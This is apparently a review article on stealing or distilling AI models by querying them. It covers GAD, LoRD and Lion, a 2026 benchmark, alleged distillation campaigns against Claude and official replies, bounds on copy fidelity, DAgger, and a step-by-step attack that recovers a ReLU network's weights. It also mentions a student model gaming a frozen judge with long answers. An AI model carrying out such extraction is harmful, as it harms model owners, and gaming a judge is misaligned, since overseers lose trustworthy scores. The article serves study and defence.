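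Chi and colleagues describe the largest student as comparable to GPT-5-Chat, but it was only 0.3 points behind on the other prompts before any training. The test therefore hardly separates the two models and can't show that the student has gained the victim's abilities. For each method, they reported the saved version of the student with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were an acceptable length. If they used the test prompts to choose it, all the trained students' scores are somewhat too high.

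Further experiments suggest why the method works. With the judge frozen after its own training, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like GPT-5-Chat's. A judge that keeps learning can correct for this. Comparing answers in pairs also helped. With a judge that classified each answer separately as the victim's or the student's, the smallest Qwen student scored 47.9 on the chat prompts, compared with 47.5 for fine-tuning and 48.9 for GAD.

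The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but received lower scores from GPT-4o. Someone who wants to copy the victim's wording closely may therefore prefer fine-tuning. GAD's judge is trained only to tell the student's answers from the victim's, so it can reward style as much as correct content.

### The attacks under equal budgets

LoRD used at most 64 queries in these tests, GAD 200,000 and Lion about 450,000. Their published results can't be compared directly because each used different models and tests. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues compared six attacks on one Llama model with the same query budget, including LoRD and GAD but not Lion. It also included SeqKD, which is plain sequence-level distillation, and SODA, which first fine-tunes the student in the same way, then trains it to prefer the victim's answers to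 its own. Another attack, QEDKS, starts from three seed questions, which it expanded into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups for a budget of 1,000 queries.

The table shows accuracy and likeness to the victim, where a likeness of 1 means identical text. Liu and colleagues tested four of the attacks at all three budgets.

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Likeness, 100 | Likeness, 1,000 | Likeness, 10,000 |
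|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| LoRD | – | 57.41% | – | – | 0.289 | – |
| GAD | – | 55.80% | – | – | 0.148 | – |

The two more elaborate methods, LoRD and GAD, did worst at 1,000 queries, but the comparison put both at a disadvantage. LoRD ran for one round of drafting and training, compared with 512 in Liang and colleagues' experiments. GAD had 1,000 recorded answers instead of 200,000, and more than half of the four-word sequences in its student's answers were repeats. GAD still had the best score of the six methods on grade-school mathematics, at 86.05%, but scored only 35.10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where SeqKD scored 58.64%.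 The results show that these methods can fail with few queries or little training, but not that they are worse than fine-tuning at full scale.

The victim probably contributed little to SeqKD's score. With the reported settings, the student received at most four weight updates at 100 queries and 32 at 1,000. At 100 queries, all four attacks had nearly the same accuracy and likeness, as one would expect if none had changed the student much. Liu and colleagues don't report the student's scores before training, so we can't check how much any attack improved it.

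More queries didn't help accuracy much and sometimes did harm. When the number of queries rose from 1,000 to 10,000, SeqKD's likeness to the victim fell from 0.337 to 0.139, and the share of repeated four-word sequences in its answers rose from 12% to 46%. A student that trains on more of the victim's answers should resemble the victim more, so something in the training probably went wrong. Fine-tuning on complete answers can't be the whole explanation, because QEDKS does the same and its likeness stayed at 0.350.

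### The campaigns reported in 2026

Companies say their commercial models have faced copying on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged 16 million exchanges with Claude, attributing more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. In a letter to two US senators in June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). That would be about 640,000 a day.

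| Attack or alleged campaign | Victim | Queries or exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| LoRD | GPT-3.5-turbo | 16 to 64 |
| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 | 100 to 10,000 |
| DeepSeek (alleged) | Claude | over 150,000 |
| GAD | GPT-5-Chat | 200,000 |
| Lion | ChatGPT | about 450,000 |
| Moonshot AI (alleged) | Claude | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax (alleged) | Claude | over 13 million |
| Alibaba (alleged) | Claude | over 28.8 million |

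The smallest alleged campaign is therefore small enough for an academic project to match, while the largest is about 64 times the size of Lion. The larger campaigns also had broader aims. Anthropic says they targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, in which a model works through a task in many steps. One such task can take dozens of exchanges, so 13 million exchanges may contain far fewer complete examples.

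Some of the alleged uses resemble published methods. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, much as ChatGPT graded answers for Lion. It says DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which a student model could learn from step by step. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

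In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* (2026), a Russian-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot had used Claude's answers to train Kimi. Real users' requests would make a good query pool because they are the kind of input the copy has to handle.

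The US government made similar accusations. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of extracting abilities from American models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's answers could produce this behavior, but Claude's writing is also common on the web, so the finding doesn't prove a deliberate campaign. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed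 to a lack of evidence for the White House's claim.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware. For example, they say Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

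The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Large language models are first trained on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share. If the claim is right, it must refer to later stages of training, where a model learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools from much less data.

The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. None of these could have contributed to the original R1, released in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give for the campaign would still be too early.

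### Replies from the accused and from China

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of using security agencies to protect private companies from competition, and promised countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the accusations an attack on China's progress in AI, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

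The six companies didn't immediately respond to Shepard's requests for comment. Alibaba also hadn't responded in June when the state-run Global Times asked it about Anthropic's letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Its article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the allegations were meant to hold back China's technological progress.

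The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies extensively distil Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) offers some support, citing a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. However, Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude broke its terms of service. A closer parallel involves two American companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

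The ministry's reply doesn't address the number of exchanges or the lists of models. Anthropic's counts come from its own records, though it says industry partners corroborated some of its findings about who was responsible. Even if every count is right, the counts don't show how much a Chinese model improved by training on Claude's answers. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same model trained without those answers, which only its developer could make.

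## Why a copy fails on inputs unlike its queries

Every attack described so far trains a student to match the victim's recorded answers. A student can match those answers closely and still behave very differently from the victim on other kinds of input, and a copier who tests it only on held-back queries won't notice. For instance, the students that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on artificial images did well on new artificial images but much worse on real ones.

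### The density-ratio bound

Suppose an input x makes up a share P(x) of the queries and a share Q(x) of the inputs in real use. Let e(x) be 1 if the student and victim disagree on x and 0 if they agree. The student's error in use, meaning how often it disagrees with the victim, is

Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · e(x).

The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more common an input is in use than among the queries. If it never exceeds λ, then

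error in use ≤ λ × error on the queries.

The ratio is infinite for inputs that the queries never cover. For two-class problems, *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a version of the limit that sets these inputs aside. If they make up a share ε of real use, and the victim always gives the same answer to the same input, the limit becomes ε + λ × error on the queries.

Suppose a model recognises road signs, and a copier tests the student on 10,000 fresh queries, of which 100, or 1%, show signs at night. In real use, 20% of images are night images, so their density ratio is 20. The student disagrees with the victim on 50 of the 10,000 queries, an error rate of 0.5%. If all 50 were night images, the student would disagree on 50% of night images and therefore on 0.2 × 50% = 10% of images in use, which is the most the bound allows (20 × 0.5%). If all 50 were daytime images, the error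 in use would be about 0.4%. If the copier had sent no night images, a 0.5% error rate on the queries would be compatible with an error of up to 20.4% in use.

A copier who knew the ratios could correct for them by counting each night query 20 times and each daytime query 0.81 times. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) recommends such weights, with the largest ones capped, because an ordinary fit can be very far from the best fit for the new inputs. But an outsider seldom knows what the victim's customers send, so the weights may be wrong. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, if the loss is never more than 1, the error estimate can be off by as much as the average error in the weights. A copier who thought that only 10% of real use was at night would estimate the 10% error as 5%.

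The bound describes the worst case, and students often do much better. A student that Truong and colleagues trained on random noise could still classify most real house numbers correctly. A student can fail for four reasons: its queries missed some kinds of input, its training stopped before it matched the victim, its design leads it to generalize differently from the victim, or it learned a shortcut.

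### Gaps in the queries

Jagielski and colleagues measured how much of a copy's behavior its queries do not determine. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, the students shared the victim's training images and procedure. The researchers also tested how often the students agreed with the victim on random pixels and on adversarial images designed to fool the victim.

| Test inputs | Different random choices | Same starting weights and order of examples |
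|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial images | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random pixels | 60.2% | 65.7% |

These models differ only by chance, yet they disagree about five times as often on adversarial images as on ordinary ones. In the last column, the only remaining source of difference is small irregularities in the graphics chips, which change the answer for a third of the random images. The training images determine how the student behaves on similar images, but much of its behaviour on other images is left to chance. Even the 60.2% may overstate what the student learned from the victim, because networks can put most random images into the same few classes.

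More queries can solve the problem for a small network. Stanton and colleagues trained a teacher on 200 handwritten digits, which made it about 85% accurate. They then trained an identical student on its answers to 60,000 digits and up to 698,000 further images of handwritten characters. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied at least 14 of every 15 mistakes.

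This didn't work for larger networks. When Stanton and colleagues trained one ResNet-56, a standard type of network, to copy another on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% however many artificial images they added. They also tried many ways of altering the training images, with five ResNet-56 networks together as the teacher. Blending pairs of images worked best, giving 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and mirror images. Adding noise or unrelated pictures made the student both less accurate and less faithful. A control student that had learned from a different teacher often agreed with this teacher almost as much as the student trained on it did, so copying explains only a small part of the 86%.

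Stanton and colleagues also tested whether reusing the teacher's training images affects how well the student matches the teacher. They trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and students on either half. Students trained on the half the teacher had not seen agreed with it more often, but the best agreement was only about 85%. They conclude that a shortage of suitable queries is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

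### Training that stops short of a match

A better explanation is that the students failed to match their teachers fully even on the images they had trained on. When the training set included 50,000 artificial images, the student matched its teacher on only 95% of its training images. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the images lowered this to about 60%, even though the two networks had the same design.

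To find out why, they distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into another network with the same architecture. The student matched the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. A perfect match was possible, because the student could have had the teacher's weights. They therefore started some students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training got stuck at a poor match when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but reached nearly 100% agreement when they made up 37.5%.

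A copier can't start there without already having the victim's weights. Knowing the random weights the victim's training started from wouldn't help. Students that started from their teacher's initial weights agreed with it on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from other weights.

More varied queries can make a student harder to train. The heavily altered images gave the lowest agreement on the training set, but higher agreement on test images than some gentler alterations. A copier who sends more varied queries therefore has to accept a worse match on those queries, and a low training loss is a poor guide to which student is the better copy.

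### Different built-in preferences

Two models can agree on every query and still differ on inputs outside the queried range. Suppose a victim returns 1 for the input 1, 2 for the input 2, and so on up to 10. A straight-line model predicts 20 for the input 20. A decision tree, which sorts inputs into ranges and gives one answer per range, predicts 10, because 20 falls into the same range as 10. Both models fit all ten answers exactly, and more queries between 1 and 10 would not show what the victim returns for 20.

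Neural networks have less obvious biases, which come from their architecture, starting weights and training method. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* cites evidence that knowing the victim's architecture raises the copy's agreement with it. In *Army of Thieves*, images designed to fool a student also fooled the victim far more often when the two shared an architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues found that a student trained from scratch was better at copying a victim that had also been trained from scratch than one that began with public pre-trained weights.

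A mismatch between learning algorithms can have a similar effect. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes attacks on a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. When the student's learning algorithm came from the same family as the victim's, the student reached the victim's full reward by the second round of imitation. When the victim was trained with the ACER algorithm and the student with PPO, the student never reached the victim's reward. This is one simple task, so it's unclear how far the result generalises.

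### Shortcuts in the data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. If every ship in the query pool is at sea, a student can match the victim's answers by recognising water, and will then fail on a ship in dry dock. The victim may have seen enough ships on land to avoid this mistake, but the student can't learn to ignore water from the victim's answers to the sea pictures.

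*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) tested students on text that differed from their training data. Both teachers and students did worse on such text, and the gap between them widened considerably. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than thirty distillation methods, all of which had substantial losses on shifted data. The widening gap is stronger evidence that the copying fails, because a student can also lose accuracy by faithfully copying a teacher that does badly on the new data.

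Kannangara and Dutta's remedy is to give less weight to training examples on which the teacher seems to rely on a shortcut. They had a language model write paraphrases of each text that kept its meaning but changed its style, vocabulary and length, then measured how much the teacher's answers varied across them. If the average difference is D, the example gets a weight proportional to e^(−D/τ), where a smaller τ reduces the weight more for the same D. An example with D = τ counts about 37% as much as one on which the teacher never changes its answer.

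This student was the most accurate on 15 of 16 shifted test sets. It gained 4.34 points over ordinary distillation on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 14.94 points on answering questions about a passage. A copier using the method would need more queries, because each paraphrase has to be sent to the victim. The method also trains on the correct labels, which an outsider may not have. Because it gives less weight to the victim's erratic answers, it should produce a more reliable model but not necessarily a more faithful copy.

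*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (Raza, Tariq and Son, 2026) suggests that a network relies on shortcuts such as textures and backgrounds early in training and later learns to suppress them. A student that sees only the finished teacher may pick up the same shortcuts from the data. The paper's method pushes the student's internal features away from those of an early version of the teacher, but someone copying a black-box model could not obtain that version. On CIFAR-100 images with blur, noise and other damage, this method had the lowest error of those compared for the hardest pair of networks. The measurements support the method better than the explanation. On a scale from −1 to 1, an ordinary student's features had an alignment of 0.00 with the shortcut direction, so there was no sign that it had relearned the shortcuts.

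### Copies that choose their own next inputs

The problem gets worse when the victim is a policy, a model that chooses actions one after another. If a student copying a driving program steers slightly wrong, it drifts towards the edge of the road. The victim rarely went there, so the copier has few examples of how the victim steers from such positions, and the student is more likely to steer wrong again.

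Training a student on a record of what the victim saw and did is known as behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly its mistakes can add up. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the student differs from the victim on a share ε of the situations that the victim meets. If J is the total cost of a run,

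J(student) ≤ J(victim) + T²ε.

At each of the T steps, the student has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore be up to about εT².

Errors can actually grow this way. Ross and colleagues give a formula for a case in which a student predicts a sequence one output at a time. If a student with an error rate of 0.1% is always given the correct previous output, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 steps. If it is given its own previous output instead, it makes about 4.7 in 100 steps and about 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of mistakes.

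Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The copier records the victim in action and trains a first student on the record.
2. The student acts, and the copier records the situations it gets into.
3. The copier asks the victim what it would do in each of those situations.
4. The copier adds these answers to all the earlier ones, trains a new student on everything and returns to step 2.

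At the end, the copier keeps the student that does best in a separate test. With enough rounds and data, Ross and colleagues prove that one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(victim) + uTε + a constant.

ε is the error of the best student on the situations from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the victim takes over straight afterwards. If the victim can steer back into its lane within a few steps, u is small and the bound on the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. For T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the bound is 0.3 plus the constant, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. ε may also differ between the two bounds, since DAgger's students have to match the victim in a wider range of situations.

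Behaviour cloning may be less fragile than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, for students trained with the cross-entropy loss, the number of recorded runs needed to keep the student's total reward within a given distance of the victim's can grow in proportion to T instead of T². This holds if the victim's choices involve no chance, the student uses the same weights at every step, and some setting of those weights reproduces the victim exactly. Under these conditions, DAgger's extra questions bring no general advantage. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't widen the gap between student and victim once rewards were adjusted for length. The result is consistent with the bound from Ross and colleagues, which takes the error rate ε as given. But a copier can't be sure that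 its student can reproduce an unknown victim exactly, and Foster and colleagues expect that asking the victim for corrections often helps in practice.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can be much harder to copy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even in a system that returns to a stable state on its own. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, then 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000. The same paper finds that recordings with good coverage prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes collecting more exploratory recordings and having the student commit to several actions at a time as remedies.

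### Copying a policy without its environment

DAgger needs an environment or simulator in which the student can act. Without one, a copier can still send invented situations to the victim, but doesn't know which situations the victim normally encounters. Difficulty of imitation is a useful clue, because a policy is harder to imitate in its normal situations than in unrealistic ones. This may be because a controller often responds to an unrealistic input by pushing its controls to the limit, which is easy to predict.

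A copier can use this clue to estimate which inputs are normal. They guess a distribution of situations, query the victim with samples from it and train a student on the answers. A second network, called a reward model, scores the samples to help correct the guess for the next round. On a range of control tasks, this approach has consistently beaten earlier data-free attacks adapted to policies. It can recover which inputs are typical but not how one situation leads to the next, so compounding errors remain a risk.

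### Recovering the weights instead

These difficulties affect students that learn from examples. A copier who can calculate the victim's weights doesn't need realistic queries, because a model with equivalent weights gives the same answers on every input. Calculating the weights is possible for logistic regression and, as Jagielski and colleagues showed, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs unchanged.

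The output of such a network changes linearly with its input except where a neuron switches on or off. The attack uses this in four stages.

1. The copier finds the creases. If the output starts at 1 with a slope of 2 and ends one unit later at 2 with a slope of −1, the two straight lines meet two-thirds of the way along, at a height of 2.33. The copier queries that point. If the victim returns 2.33, there is only one crease in between, and otherwise the copier searches shorter stretches.
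2. At each crease, the copier measures how much the slope changes in the direction of each input feature. The ratios between these changes give the neuron's weights, except for one overall sign.
3. The copier finds the sign with inputs that set every other neuron to zero, by checking in which direction the remaining neuron switches on.
4. With the first layer known, the rest is a set of linear equations.

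For a network with 12,500 weights trained on handwritten digits, the attack took about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the victim on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights, it took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy differed on two images. Networks of the same size trained on CIFAR-10 gave the same results, since the attack doesn't depend on what the images show. In larger networks, an occasional wrong weight can spoil the calculation. One copy agreed with its victim on only 80% of images until the researchers kept most of the recovered first layer and trained the rest, which raised agreement to 99.75%. The copy of a network with 400,000 weights reached 99.31% the same way. Adversarial images designed on the copies fooled the victims every time, whereas trained students agreed with their Fashion-MNIST victim on only about two-thirds of adversarial images.

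The attack needs very precise logits and a network with fewer hidden neurons than input features. It doesn't extend to deeper networks because the copier can't easily tell which layer a crease comes from, can't directly control the inputs to later layers, and carries small numerical errors from each layer into the next. Commercial image classifiers and chatbots have many layers, so in practice their copiers have to learn from examples.

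Theory gives a further reason to expect imperfect copies. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks with random weights, the number of examples needed to learn a faithful copy grows exponentially with the number of layers under gradient descent and most other common training methods. Trained networks have more structure than random ones, so the result suggests that they could be hard to copy but doesn't prove it. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case, even with access to both sets of weights.

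### Students that match or beat the victim

Some students did better on new data than the models they copied. These include the small search model that learned from ChatGPT's rankings, one of Raj and Varma's CIFAR-10 students and some of Stanton and colleagues' CIFAR-100 students. They could outperform the originals only because they were imperfect copies. Someone who wants a working product may therefore benefit from a student whose inductive biases differ from the victim's.

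Closer imitation helps more when the teacher is much better than the student could become alone. Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was a group of three networks, adding artificial images raised both the student's agreement with the teacher and its accuracy. The student that agreed most with such a group was always the best calibrated, meaning its stated confidence came closest to how often it was right. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that on small datasets, the gains from distillation rise with agreement, though agreement never reaches 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak link between the two.

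A victim model's answers can be better training material than human labels. When Jagielski and colleagues copied an image model trained on Instagram pictures, their best student was 64.5% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 62.5% when it was trained the same way on ImageNet's own labels. Both results were well below the victim's 84.2%.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a good score alone should not count as evidence of successful distillation. Much of the research on extraction reports little beyond such a score. For 26 of the 44 image attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues list in "Attackers Can Do Better", the published results include the student's accuracy but not its agreement with the victim.

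## What imitation of language models transfers and what it misses

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers wrote like ChatGPT but gained almost none of its knowledge. The paper was testing a belief, held by many developers in early 2023, that this kind of fine-tuning could produce a model nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their model's quality at 90% of ChatGPT's.

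### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. For broad imitation, they used answers from ChatGPT that people had already posted online, so they didn't have to query ChatGPT themselves. The collection included about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. For narrow imitation, they chose Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with short answers. Starting from ten examples, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions and answer them.

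About 70 crowd workers compared the broad copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the best copy's answer as equal or better about 70% of the time. Adding training data soon stopped improving the ratings, but starting from a larger model improved them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

The copies learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and a copy trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. This was close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 classified 98% of the copy's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 57% for the original LLaMA. In one example, the best copy explained the difference between two learning algorithms with the same layout as ChatGPT, from the opening overview to the closing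 summary, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge can easily miss such errors. Gudibande and colleagues also showed the raters no coding prompts, because they thought the raters couldn't judge the answers reliably.

However, the broad copies did no better than the original models on any benchmark tested, including the knowledge test MMLU and a programming test, and sometimes did worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

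| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the benchmark | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow set closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Some of this gain probably came from learning the format. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. The 6,000 examples trained the copy to reply in a few words, while the broad conversations trained it to write paragraphs, which could be marked wrong even when they contained the right answer. Format is less likely to explain the lack of progress on MMLU, which is multiple choice.

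Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, its original training on a vast amount of text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set. They also warn that imitating a better model can do harm, because training a student to state facts it never learned teaches it to guess. They tested only plain fine-tuning and acknowledge that more advanced methods might do better.

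### A thousand worked solutions

Two years later, small training sets produced much larger gains. By then some models wrote out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before answering. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected traces for 59,029 questions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and selected 1,000 of them in three steps.

1. They removed questions with formatting faults or failed queries, which left 51,581.
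2. They removed questions that either of two open Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496.
3. They drew questions from 50 subject areas, mostly in mathematics and science, favouring those with long traces.

Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these traces took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips. The student was also tested with budget forcing, in which a program adds the word "Wait" when the student is about to stop reasoning, so that it continues. In one example, the student first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

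*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known experiment with a large training set. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on samples from its own reasoning model, R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the training set had about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, such as writing and role-play. This was ordinary distillation, since DeepSeek owned both teacher and students. But the students learned only from text, so an outsider with R1's full traces could have done the same.

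Muennighoff and colleagues collected the results in the table. AIME is a difficult American mathematics exam with 30 problems, MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. All the students have 32 billion weights.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
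| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B, trained on R1's traces | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's R1-distilled Qwen | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | 60.0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

After training on 1,000 examples, the s1 student solved 17 AIME problems, up from 8 and one fewer than its teacher. This result is more consistent with those of 2023 than it seems, because the s1 examples were mostly of the same kind as the test problems. The fairer comparison is with the narrow copies of 2023, which also improved.

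In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples. They filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817, keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They used official solutions where these existed and added others, so LIMO is evidence about worked reasoning in general more than about copying one particular model. Their student model reached 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH.

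They also report a gain of 40.5 percentage points across ten varied benchmarks, including unfamiliar kinds of task. This is weaker evidence of general skill than it sounds, because they measured the gain against models trained on a hundred times more examples, not against their own student before training. Those earlier fine-tuned models scored only 6.5% on AIME and 59.2% on MATH. The untrained Qwen model in the table above did much better, so the gain may partly reflect poor comparison models. The s1 student's rise of 10.6 points on GPQA is smaller but easier to interpret, because it starts from the student's own score. However, GPQA was not entirely unfamiliar, since the s1 question pool included olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

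### Drawing out an ability the student already had

A thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student had already learned to reason during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and that fine-tuning only activated this ability. Ye and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a few examples are enough if the model already has the knowledge and the examples show it how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the s1 experiments again, treats this explanation as a finding of those experiments.

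Errors in the training data are good evidence for this explanation. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces in s1 to be correct. A student model can still learn to work in small steps and check its results from a wrong solution, but it is unlikely to learn much mathematics from one. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of the 1,000 took 56 times as much computing, and the resulting model solved only one more AIME problem. With so few problems, though, the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

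The explanation also fits the 2023 failures, because older models had seen much less mathematics. According to Ye and colleagues, Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone.

Other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because some demonstrations of careful reasoning activate the ability better than others. Training on a thousand examples chosen at random gave 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the selected set. A thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as no training. On the easier MATH500, every selection reached at least 90%. Simple examples may therefore be enough to bring out the easier skills, while the hardest problems need demanding ones.

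The R1-distilled student also beat s1 by about 16 points on AIME. Larger training sets may teach something new, but the difference could equally come from the teacher, because R1 was much better at AIME than Gemini. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, was trained on R1's traces instead of Gemini's, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe it as better.

They also asked the untrained Qwen model each question up to 64 times and took its most common answer, but this never matched s1. That doesn't rule out a hidden ability, since the right answer could appear in 5 of 64 attempts without being the most common. Counting the questions where at least one attempt succeeds would be a better test. The hypothesis is also hard to refute as Ye and colleagues state it, because they can attribute any failure to missing knowledge or poor examples.

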